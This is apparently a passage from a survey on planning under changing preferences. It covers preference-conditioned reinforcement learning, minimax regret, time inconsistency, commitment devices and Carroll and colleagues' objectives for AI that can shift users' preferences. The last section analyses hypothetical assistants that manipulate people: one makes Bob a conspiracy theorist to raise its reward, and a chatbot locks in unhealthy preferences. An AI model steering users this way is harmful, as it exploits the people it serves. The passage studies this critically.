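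A simple repair, relabelling with a mix of three parts requested weights to one part achieved weights, cut the 69% to 6% and restored normal performance in 16 of the 19 cases. These tasks had only two or three objectives, so it isn't clear how well the repair works with more.

Language models can take preference weights as text. In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) begin each prompt with an instruction such as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful". They found that the right choice of training weights depends on the objectives. Training mostly on even balances was enough for harmlessness and helpfulness, but the model lost most of its range of trade-offs between humour and helpfulness. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore shifts training towards the weights under which the model currently scores worst. It achieved the best range of trade-offs on most of their tasks with 8.95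 GPU hours of training, about a tenth of what was needed to train a separate model for each preference.

However, training for flexibility may reduce overall performance. *MATO* (2026) reports that language models trained for many trade-offs respond smoothly to changes in the weights but satisfy preferences less well overall than models that are only given a prompt describing those preferences. The prompted models, though, respond poorly to the exact weights.

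### Acting before the weights are known

All these methods require the current weights when the agent acts. On the first day with a new owner, or just after a change, the robot may know only that w lies between 0 and 1. It can then choose a policy by its worst case.

The maximin rule picks the policy with the highest worst-case value. Minimax regret instead compares each policy with the best one for each possible reward function r:

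regret(π, r) = maxπ′ Vᵣ(π′) − Vᵣ(π)

Minimax regret picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Unlike dynamic regret, the regret used here compares each policy with a single best policy for a fixed preference. In the example, each policy has its largest regret at w = 0 or w = 1.

| Policy | Worst-case value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast (10, 0) | 0 | 10 |
| Always quiet (0, 10) | 0 | 10 |
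| Always medium (6, 6) | 6 | 4 |
| Mostly fast (8, 2) | 2 | 8 |

Maximin and minimax regret both lead to medium here, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose the owner either wants speed, which makes fast worth 10 and medium worth 6, or has a headache, which makes fast worth 0 and medium worth 1. Maximin selects medium because its worst value is 1, while fast's is 0. Minimax regret selects fast because its largest regret is 1, while medium's is 4.

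Under maximin, a possible preference that nothing can satisfy may determine the whole plan. Regan and Boutilier (2012) criticise maximin as conservative for this kind of reason in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*. In *Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) likewise present minimax regret as a way to be robust without being overly cautious.

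The same objection applies to MAESTRO, which selects weights where the agent's score is low rather than where its regret is high. In the four-policy example, even a perfectly trained agent scores only 6 at w = 0.5 but 10 at w = 1. The method would probably keep training on even balances because scores there are low, whether or not the agent had anything left to learn.

Minimax regret is harder to compute than maximin. A maximin planner can work step by step, as with the Bellman equation, by assuming the worst reward at each step. Regan and Boutilier note that doing this with regret gives an imaginary opponent too much power, because it could choose a new preference at every step. They therefore alternate between two calculations. The first finds the best policy against a short list of reward functions. The second finds the reward function under which that policy has the most regret and adds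 it to the list. They stop when the second calculation finds no reward function that causes more regret than those already listed. The resulting policy protects against one unknown preference that stays the same. If the owner may change her mind every day, an opponent that can choose a new preference at every step is more realistic.

The robot can also prepare more than one policy. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) applies minimax regret to small sets of policies. If the robot stores the fast and quiet policies and learns w before choosing between them, its largest regret is 1, at w = 0.5, compared with 4 if it stores only the medium policy. Adding the medium policy as a third option reduces the largest regret to zero.

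### Caution and questions

Minimax regret can be too cautious because it ignores probabilities. If the owner has a 95% chance of caring only about speed and a 5% chance of caring only about quiet, the fast option has an expected value of 9.5 and the medium option only 6, but the rule still picks medium. Someone with trustworthy probabilities should use them. The rule is more attractive when nobody has a basis for estimating them, but even then, a robot that always compromises would leave most owners slightly dissatisfied.

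Regan and Boutilier narrow the set of possible preferences by asking questions. In the example, the robot could ask whether the owner cares more about speed than quiet. If she does, w is at least 0.5, and always cleaning in fast mode has a largest regret of only 1. The robot could then ask whether speed accounts for at least 60% of what she cares about. If so, fast mode is best, and if not, medium is. After these two answers the regret is zero, even though w could still be anywhere between 0.6 and 1.

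The experiments show the same effect on a larger scale. Regan and Boutilier's system uses yes-or-no questions about whether the reward for an action in a given state exceeds some number. It prioritises rewards that are very uncertain and that matter often in either its current plan or the plan that would cause it the most regret. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, it found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average, and a nearly optimal one after fewer than 50. It left about two thirds of the original uncertainty unresolved because resolving it wouldn't have changed the decision. In a problem about allocating computing resources, its questions covered only 12% of the rewards, compared with about 68% for a similar system based on maximin.

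This is a good reply to the charge of caution, but a hundred questions is a lot for a household robot to ask, and the simulated users always answered correctly and had fixed preferences. If w can move by up to 0.01 a day, then ten days after an answer shows that w is at least 0.6, it could be as low as 0.5, and the largest regret of the fast policy is back up to 1. The robot would have to ask again from time to time. For this it needs only a limit on how fast preferences move, not the probabilities of change.

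### What preparation leaves out

Someone still has to supply the weights, or the robot has to infer them from behaviour, which is as difficult as learning any hidden preference. A conditioned policy will act on the weights it receives even if they are outdated. If the robot still uses a w of 0.7 after the true w has fallen to 0.5, it cleans in fast mode and gets a value of 5 instead of 6.

The weights also cover only the listed objectives. If the owner comes to care about what the robot records, no weighting of speed and quiet can express that preference. This is another case of limited awareness. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that some performance guarantees hold even if the features cannot express the new reward exactly. These guarantees should help if the new concern is minor or closely tied to the old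 objectives. If it is major, the robot could add a feature for recording and work out how much each stored policy records, but it would have trained none of them to record less.

A policy may also fail for weights outside the range it trained on. *One Model for All* (2026) points out that if training includes the extremes, such as all weight on one objective, every valid set of weights lies between them. Its tests on "unseen preferences" are therefore tests of interpolation. But preferences can fall outside that range. For example, an owner who likes to hear where the robot is would give quiet a negative weight. *Steerable Adversarial Scenario Generation through Test-Time Preference Alignment* (2025) tested something similar by blending the parameters of two models, one trained for realistic scenarios and one for adversarial ones. Rewards dropped sharply when the blend went beyond either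 model. Adding multiples of the learned change in parameters was much more stable, so extrapolation may be workable, but designers would need to test it for each system.

Even with the right preference weights, a conditioned policy usually plans as if they were permanent. Li (2024), in *Multi-expert Preference Alignment in Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly treats a changing preference as a series of situations with fixed preferences. BECON has a similar limitation, although it trains under drift. Bui and Huynh define the goal as a sum of rewards, each weighted by the preferences at that step, but the agent chooses its actions by applying its current weight estimate to all predicted future rewards.

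One practical remedy is to slow the changes down. *Transporting Unsecured Stacked Payloads with a Quadrupedal Robot via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a fixed multi-objective policy and a second network that adjusts the weights on its objectives to suit the situation. The second network updates these weights less often than the robot moves, and training penalises large jumps between updates. This prevents erratic behaviour, but it doesn't indicate whether a change is likely to last.

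The robot that replanned every morning lost reward for the same reason. If it also has a medium mode, using that every day can be even better than staying in fast or quiet mode. Suppose w is either 0.9 or 0.1 and stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.7. Changing mode carries a penalty of 2, but the initial choice of mode carries none. A policy conditioned on today's weights cleans in fast mode when w is 0.9 and in quiet mode when it is 0.1, and is worth 3.6. Starting in fast mode on a day when w is 0.9 and never changing is worth 5.6, and using medium mode every day is worth 6. A robot whose state includes the weights and their transition probabilities would choose medium, even though medium is not the best mode for either weight.

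## Plans that later preferences may overturn

A robot that decides to clean in medium mode every day can keep to that decision because its own objective stays fixed while its owner's weights drift. The owner has a harder time keeping to her own plans. If she decides in January to go running every morning in March, a later self will have to get up and run, with whatever preferences she has by then. She is time-inconsistent if, when the time comes, she will reject the plan she considers best today.

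Changing a plan after learning something new is different from abandoning it. If she wakes up with a fever and stays in bed, she is still following her plan, since a complete version of it would have made an exception for illness. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, therefore defines dynamic consistency as carrying out the original plan in the absence of new information or involuntary error. Strotz (1955), whose *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* introduced the problem to economists, also sets aside unexpected changes of taste. The plans he studies fail even though everything turns out as the planner expected. In 1976 the economist Peter Hammond generalised the analysis to preferences that reverse between planning and acting for any reason. This includes drift that nobody can forecast exactly, as long as the planner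 knows that a reversal may happen.

### Discounting and broken plans

A person can be time-inconsistent merely because a date comes closer. Suppose she can have a reward of 5 on some day or a reward of 8 two days later. With exponential discounting and γ = 0.9 per day, the two extra days always multiply the value of the larger reward by 0.81. It is then worth 6.48, compared with 5 for the smaller reward, so she prefers to wait however far away the rewards are.

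With hyperbolic discounting, a reward t days away might count for 1/(1 + t) of its size. Ten days before the smaller reward is due, it is worth 5/11 = 0.45 and the larger one is worth 8/13 = 0.62, so she plans to wait. On the day, the smaller reward is worth 5 and the larger one only 8/3 = 2.67, so she takes the smaller one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experiments suggesting that people and other animals often reverse their preferences in this way. Its example is someone who always intends to save for retirement but, at each opportunity, prefers one more trivial indulgence.

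Strotz considers a person who divides a fixed stock of consumption over a period. At date τ, a plan is worth

Φτ = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u(C(t), t) dt

where C(t) is consumption at date t, u is the utility it gives at that moment, and λ is a weight that depends on how far away the date is. The calendar date can also matter, through u. Someone may value champagne more on their birthday, for example, but that reason for waiting doesn't change as the birthday approaches. Only λ shifts as time passes. Strotz proves that the planner will confirm every earlier plan if and only if λ(t) = kᵗ for some constant k, i.e. if discounting is exponential. The relative weight of any two future dates then stays the same as they approach.

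A three-day example shows the difference. With logarithmic utility, the best plan divides the stock in proportion to the weights of the days.

| Weights of today and the next two days | Stock | Plan on day one | What she consumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1/2, 1/4 (exponential) | 7 | 4, 2, 1 | 4, 2, 1 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3 (hyperbolic) | 11 | 6, 3, 2 | 6, 3.33, 1.67 |

In the second row, she has 5 left on day two. The last two days now have weights of 1 and 1/2 instead of 1/2 and 1/3, so she consumes two thirds of what is left instead of three fifths.

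Exponential discounting ensures that a person will keep to a plan only if their tastes are fixed. Strotz's result assumes that the present date affects only the discount weight λ. If the person's taste parameter θ changes, the utility of each day's consumption changes too, and even someone who discounts at a constant rate may abandon the plan.

### Planning around a later self

A naive planner picks the plan that looks best today and assumes she will follow it. When she reconsiders, she picks a new plan in the same way. Strotz calls naive planners spendthrifts if they discount hyperbolically, because they keep consuming more than they had planned. A sophisticated planner predicts what her later selves will do and chooses the best of the plans she will actually follow. Strotz calls this "consistent planning".

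Strotz's formula for the sophisticated plan uses a constant discount rate equal to the person's discount rate now. Robert Pollak reached a different answer in 1968. With logarithmic utility, discount weights of 1/(1 + t) for consumption t years ahead, and two years to go, a person would start by consuming at a yearly rate of 116% of her stock under Strotz's formula and 91% under Pollak's solution. Strotz's formula makes her consume too fast at the start because it applies the steep discounting of the near future to all later dates.

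Pollak also found that naive and sophisticated planners with logarithmic utility consume the same amounts. In the three-day example, the sophisticated planner knows that on day two she will consume two thirds of whatever is left. Compared with the split she prefers on day one, this lowers her utility by the same amount however much she leaves, so she has no reason to change what she consumes on day one. *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (Selden and Wei, 2015) gives conditions under which the two plans agree and someone with unchanging tastes would choose the same plan. In the example, a person with fixed weights in the ratio 18 : 10 : 5 would also consume 6, 3.33 and 1.67, so an observer could not tell from the amounts alone that the hyperbolic planner had broken a plan.

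Foresight matters more in Hammond's example of a potential addict, which Lotito describes. The person would most like to take a drug for a while and then stop, but would rather abstain than become addicted. He knows that once he has started, he will prefer to continue. The naive planner starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. The sophisticated planner sees that he wouldn't stop, so he abstains.

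In Hammond's example the change of taste is certain. Suppose instead that the robot's owner is thinking of trying an online game, and that with probability q a month of play will make her want to continue. By her present preferences, abstaining is worth 5, playing for a month and stopping is worth 8, and continuing is worth 0 because it would crowd out her evening course. Playing therefore has an expected value of 8(1 − q). Unless she can commit to stopping, she should abstain if q is above 0.375. The naive planner expects to get 8, so it plays regardless of q.

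### Two sets of preferences in one calculation

Sophisticated planning resembles solving the augmented MDP backwards, but the planner uses her later preferences to predict what will happen later and her present preferences to evaluate it. The usual Bellman equation uses a single value function for both, so it doesn't give the sophisticated plan.

Let π(s, θ) be what a self with preference θ does in situation s, and let Wη(s, θ) be the value, by preference η, of everything that happens from then on. Then

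π(s, θ) = argmaxₐ Σₛ′,θ′ T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) · [ Rθ(s, a, s′) + γWθ(s′, θ′) ]

Wη(s, θ) = Σₛ′,θ′ T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a\*) · [ Rη(s, a\*, s′) + γWη(s′, θ′) ], where a\* = π(s, θ)

If the last step is fixed, the planner can start there and work backwards. Each self chooses the action that is best by her own preferences, given what the later selves will do.

Suppose a player whose tastes have shifted would value continuing at 10. The table shows three ways to calculate what playing is worth.

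| Who decides whether to continue | Whose preferences count | Value of playing | With q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's self | Today's self | 8 | 8 |
| The later self | The later self | 8(1 − q) + 10q | 9 |
| The later self | Today's self | 8(1 − q) | 4 |

The first row uses backward induction with today's rewards at every step. It yields a plan to stop, but assumes that the later self will follow it. The second row uses the real-time reward objective, under which the game scores higher the more likely it is to change her preferences. Only the third row gives the sophisticated plan, and with q = 0.5 it is the only row whose plan is to abstain.

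Economists usually treat this as a game between the selves, which may have more than one solution. If the later self is indifferent between stopping and continuing, either choice is optimal for her, but today's self cares a great deal which she makes. Asheim (1997) argues that consistent planning requires more than subgame perfection, the standard solution of such games, in which each player does the best she can at every point.

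The model may also work without separate selves. In *Dynamic Choice under Ambiguity*, Siniscalchi (2010) studies people whose attitudes to uncertainty make them inconsistent. He shows that assumptions about how a person ranks whole decision trees beforehand are enough to characterise consistent planning. Similarly, the amount the owner would pay today to rule out continuing is evidence of how likely she thinks the change is.

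### Binding oneself

Suppose the game's maker also offers an account that closes for good after a month. Because it costs a little more, playing on it is worth 7 instead of 8. Binding herself this way is better than playing on an open account if 7 > 8(1 − q), that is, if q is above 0.125.

| Chance q of wanting to continue | Open account | Best choice without binding | Best choice with binding |
|---|---|---|---|
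| 0.05 | 7.6 | Play, 7.6 | Play on the open account, 7.6 |
| 0.25 | 6 | Play, 6 | Bind, 7 |
| 0.5 | 4 | Abstain, 5 | Bind, 7 |

When q = 0.25, foresight alone doesn't help, because without the closing account the sophisticated planner does the same as the naive one. The closing account is worth an extra 1 to her when q = 0.25 and an extra 2 when q = 0.5.

She only needs to judge whether q is above 0.125, and the two possible mistakes are not equally bad. If she thinks q is 0.05 when it is really 0.5, she plays on the open account and loses 3 on average compared with binding. If she thinks q is 0.5 when it is really 0.05, she binds and loses only 0.6 on average compared with the open account. By her present preferences, binding leaves her at most 1 worse off than the best choice, while the open account can leave her 7 worse off.

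Strotz gives many examples of commitment, including savings clubs with low returns and his own choice to be paid his salary over twelve months instead of nine, even though this lost him interest. He points out that people should expect to regret a commitment later, since otherwise it would have no purpose. People who discount hyperbolically also find it easier to bind themselves if the commitment starts later. The US Army used this by offering volunteers a furlough that began the day they enlisted.

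The most famous example of commitment is Odysseus, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without going to them. *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (Hammond, 2026) uses the story instead to illustrate how a decision tree can grow. Earlier sailors thought they were choosing only between a short route and a long one. The sorceress Kirke told Odysseus about the Sirens, then about putting wax in the sailors' ears, and finally about the mast. Each piece of advice added a branch to his decision tree. Backward induction couldn't have supplied these branches, because it works only on those the planner already has.

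Hammond calls such trees "enlivened" and assumes that nobody can describe in advance all the ways they may grow. He proposes that planners cut the tree off at some point, estimate what each cut branch would be worth, and expand the tree before the next decision. The owner could do this without listing everything she might want after a month of play. But she would still need to estimate what the open account is worth, and that estimate depends on how she expects to change.

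### A change one might come to endorse

People would probably commit themselves in advance more often if they knew what they would want later. Strotz attributes the rarity of commitment to uncertainty about future tastes and opportunities. The same uncertainty makes people willing to pay for a larger set of options, which conflicts with commitment because committing removes options.

The calculation for the game leaves out this conflict because it assigns 0 to continuing, whatever the reason. But after a month the owner may care more about designing levels for the game than about her evening course, and ten years later she may be glad that she continued. Closing the account prevents this change just as it prevents a compulsion. By her present preferences both outcomes are bad, so she will never count the blocked change as a loss.

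To count it, she has to give some weight to preferences she doesn't have yet, and whether she should is a separate question. Suppose she assigns continuing a value of 10 if she would later endorse the change, and still 0 if she would not. If e is the share of changes she would endorse, the open account is worth 8(1 − q) + 10qe. This is better than binding if e is above 0.6 when q = 0.5, or above 0.4 when q = 0.25. So she has to forecast both how likely a change is and what kind it will be, and the kind is probably harder to predict.

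As a compromise, she can make the commitment reversible after a delay. If she has to wait four weeks to reopen the account, only an interest that lasts longer than a passing craving will lead her to do so. This works only if the changes she fears don't last as long as the ones she would endorse. An addiction may easily last more than four weeks, and some good changes can easily fade during the wait.

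### Resolute choice

A resolute planner who decides to play for a month and then stop will stop, even if by then she would prefer to continue. The philosopher Edward McClennen developed this approach in 1990. As Lotito explains, the resolute agent later acts on the evaluation she made at the start. In the potential addict's case, she would take the drug and then stop as planned.

This gives the best result by her present preferences, 8, and doesn't require the closing account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports a similar criticism of Odysseus, that he did well to have himself tied up, given what he expected of himself, but would have done better to sail past freely and go home.

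Resolution is most convincing when the person's tastes stay the same. Suppose she has an 11% chance of reaching a second stage, where she chooses between a sure million dollars and a gamble that pays five million with probability 10/11 and otherwise nothing. Beforehand, the gamble gives her a 10% chance of five million and the safe choice an 11% chance of one million, so she may well plan to gamble. Once she reaches the second stage, she may prefer certainty and take the million. Her attitude to money hasn't changed, and she has learned only that she reached the second stage, which her plan had allowed for, so it seems reasonable to tell her to stick to the plan. Lotito traces this kind of argument to Howard Raiffa.

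*Dynamic Choice* also discusses the philosopher Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", whose preferences are constant too. A device on his body has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he can receive $10,000 for moving up one setting, but he can never go back permanently. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so he always prefers to move up, yet he would rather be at 0 than in agony at 1,000. If he chose a stopping point in advance and kept to it, he could become rich without ending up in agony.

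The game is different because the owner's wants may change. The main objection to resolute choice is that it's unclear what it would mean to choose against one's own all-things-considered preferences. Suppose a player's tastes have shifted, and she now values continuing at 10 and stopping at 3. She will stop only if keeping her resolution is worth more than 7 to her. But then that value belongs in the description of the outcomes, and she prefers to stop after all. If she stops because she can't do otherwise, the resolution was a way of binding herself. *Decision Theory* therefore sides with the sophisticated planner, and suggests that defenders of resolute choice may have in mind cases where the agent isn't really free to choose later.

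One could reply that a craving is not a considered preference and that she does better to ignore it. This is plausible for some cravings, but in those cases her deeper preference for stopping never changed, and acting on it requires no special theory of resolve. If her deeper preference has changed, the defender has to explain why she should still act on the old one.

Even so, people sometimes keep resolutions that they would rather break at the time, and a planner can take this ability into account. Suppose that if her tastes shift, she will still stop with probability r. Playing on an open account with a resolution to stop is then worth 8[1 − q(1 − r)], which is better than binding if q(1 − r) is below 0.125. With q = 0.5 she needs r above 0.75, and with q = 0.25 she needs r above 0.5. A perfectly resolute planner could ignore q, but anyone else has to forecast her own willpower. People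 who have often broken resolutions have reason to doubt theirs.

A resolution also leaves her free to reconsider if she comes to care about the game in a way she would endorse. But this freedom weakens the resolution, because a player who badly wants to continue can easily persuade herself that her new taste is an improvement.

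## Which of a person's successive preferences should count

The player who wants to continue and the woman who opened the account disagree about whether the new taste is an improvement, and predicting the change more accurately would not settle which of them is right. The same question arises for an AI system that acts for someone over a long period. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Even if the assistant had predicted the day of the second request, it would still have to go against either her earlier request or her later one.

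### Normative ambiguity

In a DR-MDP, a policy is optimal with respect to a preference θ if it has the highest expected total reward according to θ over the whole trajectory, including steps at which the person has a different preference. The problem is normatively ambiguous if no single policy is optimal with respect to every preference the person could come to have.

In the main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. If it does, he becomes a conspiracy theorist or remains one. If it leaves him alone, he has his natural preferences at the next step. The table gives the reward for each action under each preference.

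| Bob's preferences | Leave him alone | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | 10 | −100 |
| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Both rows apply at all times. With his natural preferences, Bob does not want to see this material, even in a future where he believes it. As a conspiracy theorist, he wants to see it, even in a future where he no longer believes it. The best policy according to the first row is never to show the material, and according to the second it is always to show it, so the problem is normatively ambiguous.

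Suppose Bob starts with his natural preferences, and the system evaluates each step by the preferences he has at that step. The first conspiracy theory earns −100 and each later one earns 100. Over H steps, always showing him conspiracy theories earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone earns 10H. For two steps, the totals are 0 with conspiracy theories and 20 without. For three, they are 100 and 30. From three steps on, the system does best by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist. By his natural preferences, three steps of conspiracy theories are worth −300, compared with 30 if the system leaves him alone.

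### Eight objectives and two lives

Carroll and colleagues test their eight objectives on Bob and several other small examples, including one they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit. In that example, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike being one.

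Let rₜ(θ) be the reward that preference θ assigns to step t, and let P₀(θₜ = θ) be the probability that the person would have preference θ at that step if the system did nothing. The table gives the best policy under each objective, assuming that Bob starts with his natural preferences and has at least three steps left. The system maximises the expected value of the formula for every objective except the last.

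| Objective | Formula | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ) | Show | Leave alone |
| Final reward | Σₜ rₜ(θ_H) | Show | Push him to write until the last step |
| Initial reward | Σₜ rₜ(θ₀) | Leave alone | Push him to write |
| Natural shifts reward | Σₜ Σθ P₀(θₜ = θ) · rₜ(θ) | Leave alone | Push him to write |
| Constrained real-time reward | Σₜ rₜ(θₜ), if preferences evolve as they would without the system | Leave alone | Leave alone |
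| Myopic reward | rₜ(θₜ), for one step at a time | Leave alone | Push him to write |
| Privileged reward | Σₜ rₜ(θ\*), for one chosen θ\* | Depends on θ\* | Depends on θ\* |
| ParetoUD | No sum: every possible preference must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction | Leave alone | Leave alone |

### Judging by preferences the system can change

The case for the real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. Bob's example counts against this objective because the system can get more reward by changing the preferences Bob uses to judge later moments. A defender could reply that if the reward values are accurate, Bob gains more than he loses, so the system should change his preferences.

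This reply assumes that rewards from different times can be added up and that Bob's two selves use the same scale. Both assumptions are controversial. The philosopher James Griffin criticised the first in 1986 as a "totting-up" model of well-being. The second is hard to guarantee when people report their own ratings, because each self has a reason to exaggerate. Over 100 steps, showing conspiracy theories yields a total reward of 9,800, and leaving Bob alone yields 1,000. To protect himself, natural Bob would have to rate the first conspiracy theory below −8,900 instead of −100. But the conspiracy theorist could then raise his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop.

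Carroll and colleagues also construct a case in which maximising the real-time reward leads a system to influence a person, even though both of the person's possible preferences rate being left alone higher. Under the first preference, the person gives 5 to being left alone and 0 to being influenced. Under the second, which the influence produces, the person gives 25 and 20. Over ten steps starting from the first preference, leaving the person alone earns 50, while influencing them until the last step earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. The system influences the person because someone with the second preference gives higher marks to both options.

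The case for the final reward is instead that people refine their judgement over time, so hindsight should be the best guide. But this gives the system even more freedom to influence people, because their earlier preferences don't count at all. In Bob's case, a single step is enough: if the system shows him a conspiracy theory, he becomes a conspiracy theorist and rates that choice 100, whereas if it leaves him alone, he rates that choice 10.

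### Judging by preferences the system cannot change

If only a person's initial preferences count, the system cannot improve its score by changing them. This protects Bob as long as he starts with his natural preferences. If he starts as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep him one and to steer him back if he loses interest. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. They describe a therapy chatbot that learns a client's preferences at the start of treatment, when he approves of his unhealthy thought patterns. To serve those preferences, the chatbot would encourage the patterns even if he was about to question them.

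A system that maximises the initial reward can also destroy the preferences that reward represents. Derek wants to be a poet, so his assistant gets him to write, and he turns into someone who hates writing. His initial preferences still favour poetry, so the assistant keeps him writing. By his new preferences, each step is worth −10. If a step is a month, ten years of poetry add up to −1,200 by those preferences, and the initial reward doesn't count any of this.

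Derek wanted to be a poet even if it made him unhappy, so one might object that he knew what he was asking for. This is a serious objection, and many people admire those who persist with a vocation despite great hardship. But they usually admire people who still care about the vocation. Derek no longer does, and only his assistant is still pursuing his ambition.

The natural shifts reward is meant to avoid lock-in by evaluating each moment by the preferences the person would have had then without the system. If Bob would have become interested in gardening on his own, the system should serve that interest when it would have arisen. For Derek this makes no difference, because without the assistant he would have stayed an ambitious man who never writes. The assistant therefore evaluates his whole life as a poet by the preferences of a Derek who never became one. The objective also gives the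 system no credit for helping someone develop better preferences than they would have developed alone.

The privileged reward relies on a single preference θ\* that someone has judged correct. One such proposal is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", which would serve, roughly, what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. The objective is sound if θ\* is well chosen, but choosing θ\* is the original problem. Nobody can interview the idealised person, since nobody has ever been in that state. And if θ\* were Derek's ambition, his assistant would again push him into a life he dislikes.

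### Limiting what the system may do

A myopic system maximises only the current step's reward, so it seems to have no reason to try to change anyone. It leaves Bob's natural preferences unchanged, but if he is already a conspiracy theorist, it keeps showing him conspiracy theories. It can also change people by accident. In another example, clickbait earns the highest reward at the moment of the click but leaves the reader disillusioned with everything the system recommends afterwards.

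The constrained real-time reward rules out influence directly. The system may maximise the real-time reward only with policies under which the person's preferences evolve exactly as they would have without the system. This gives good results for both Bob and Derek, but it would prevent an educational assistant or a therapy chatbot from doing much of its work, since people use these partly to change themselves.

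In one example, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to pursue either career. The constraint forbids any persuasion that would change what Taylor goes on to want, even though the undecided Taylor, the cook and the teacher would all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome.

ParetoUD was designed for cases like Taylor's. A policy π is unambiguously desirable (the "UD" in the name) if

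EUθ(π) ≥ EUθ(π₀) for every preference θ the person could come to have

where EUθ is the expected total reward when θ evaluates the whole trajectory, and π₀ is the policy of doing nothing. From the policies that pass this test, the system chooses one that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one. Persuading Taylor to become a cook qualifies, as does persuading Taylor to become a teacher. ParetoUD doesn't favour either.

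ParetoUD is safe by construction, because no possible self can expect to do worse than without the system. Each of the other seven objectives can select a policy that fails this test. ParetoUD also doesn't compare ratings between selves, so a self gains nothing by exaggerating. If the conspiracy theorist multiplied all his ratings by a thousand, the system would still leave Bob alone.

Under this test, any one of a person's selves can rule out a policy. Natural Bob gives being left alone a 10, his highest possible rating, so a policy that shows him even one conspiracy theory lowers his total and fails. If inaction is strictly better than every other policy under even one reachable preference, only inaction passes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that designers in this position should ask whether to build the system at all. That advice is reasonable for a conspiracy feed, but the same test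 would also rule out many useful products, because a preference for inaction in a single lazy mood could be enough to make them fail.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as doing nothing. For a social media feed, researchers have used several baselines, including posts in reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform at all. A policy might be better than random recommendations for every possible self but worse than no platform for some of them. Designers therefore have to judge which baseline to use before they can apply the objective, although it was meant to avoid such judgements.

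### The same numbers with a different story

Each of the eight objectives fails somewhere, and Carroll and colleagues argue that no general objective can be right everywhere. Their argument relies on the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. Her AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, she rates being left alone at 10 and a nudge at −100. When energised, she rates being left alone at −100 and a nudge at 100, even for times when she will be tired and won't want a nudge.

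These are Bob's numbers, and the transitions are the same too. The argument then has five steps:

1. A general objective selects a policy using only the states, actions, transition probabilities and reward functions.
2. Bob's problem and Diana's problem are identical in all these respects.
3. A general objective therefore recommends influence in both cases or in neither.
4. The right policy is to leave Bob alone and to nudge Diana.
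5. So every general objective gives the wrong answer in at least one case.

If this is correct, a designer can't infer the right behaviour from the structure of the model, even if exactly one behaviour is right. A designer who knows both stories can write one objective for Bob and another for Diana, but this is impractical for a system that may affect someone's hobbies, travel plans and politics, because the designer would have to foresee every case.

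The fourth step is the easiest to doubt. Carroll and colleagues accept it only for the sake of argument, and they point out that nudging Diana may be paternalistic. Someone who thinks she has every right to stay on the couch could use the initial reward for both cases, but they would then have to give the same answer in every case with these numbers. Suppose a stroke patient dreads each physiotherapy session until it has begun, and is then glad of it and wants more. Few people would want the hospital to stop suggesting sessions. Avoiding the argument's conclusion requires rejecting every such example, which seems much harder than rejecting Diana's.

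A better objection is that the second step holds only because the models leave out relevant facts. Bob's new preferences presumably rest on false beliefs, while Diana's rest on how she feels after exercise. If the models included this difference, an objective could treat the two cases differently. For example, it could evaluate every step by what the person would want with correct beliefs, a possibility Carroll and colleagues mention. This would probably resolve Bob's case but not Derek's, because Derek has no false beliefs about poetry and just stops wanting to write it.

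They reply that nobody can put everything morally relevant into a model or get people to express it all as rewards. In practice, a system that learned Bob's and Diana's rewards by asking them could easily arrive at the same numbers. They add that this could happen even if each reward function were accurate for its own self, provided that different people and different selves do not rate on the same scale.

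The reply is convincing in practice, but the objection still stands in principle, because the argument proves only that these particular models omit something. Adding the missing facts, however, would still leave the designer with a moral judgement to make. If the state recorded that someone had deceived Bob, the designer would have to decide how much a preference produced by deception should count.

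### Past, present and future selves

Philosophers have asked the same question about people who decide for themselves. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit considers someone who, when young, wanted to become a poet even if he later stopped wanting to. He has since stopped. Most people would say that he now has no reason to write poems, so they seem to give past desires no weight. Yet many of them also think it irrational to ignore one's future desires. It is hard to defend both views by appealing to a person's whole life, which includes the past as much as the future.

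Parfit contrasts the self-interest theory of rational choice, on which a person should do what will be best for them over their whole life, with the present-aim theory, on which they should do what best serves their current aims. Carroll and colleagues compare the present-aim theory to their initial reward objective, perhaps with the assistant replanning as the person's aims change. With replanning, Derek's assistant would still get him to start writing, but it would let him stop as soon as he no longer wanted to.

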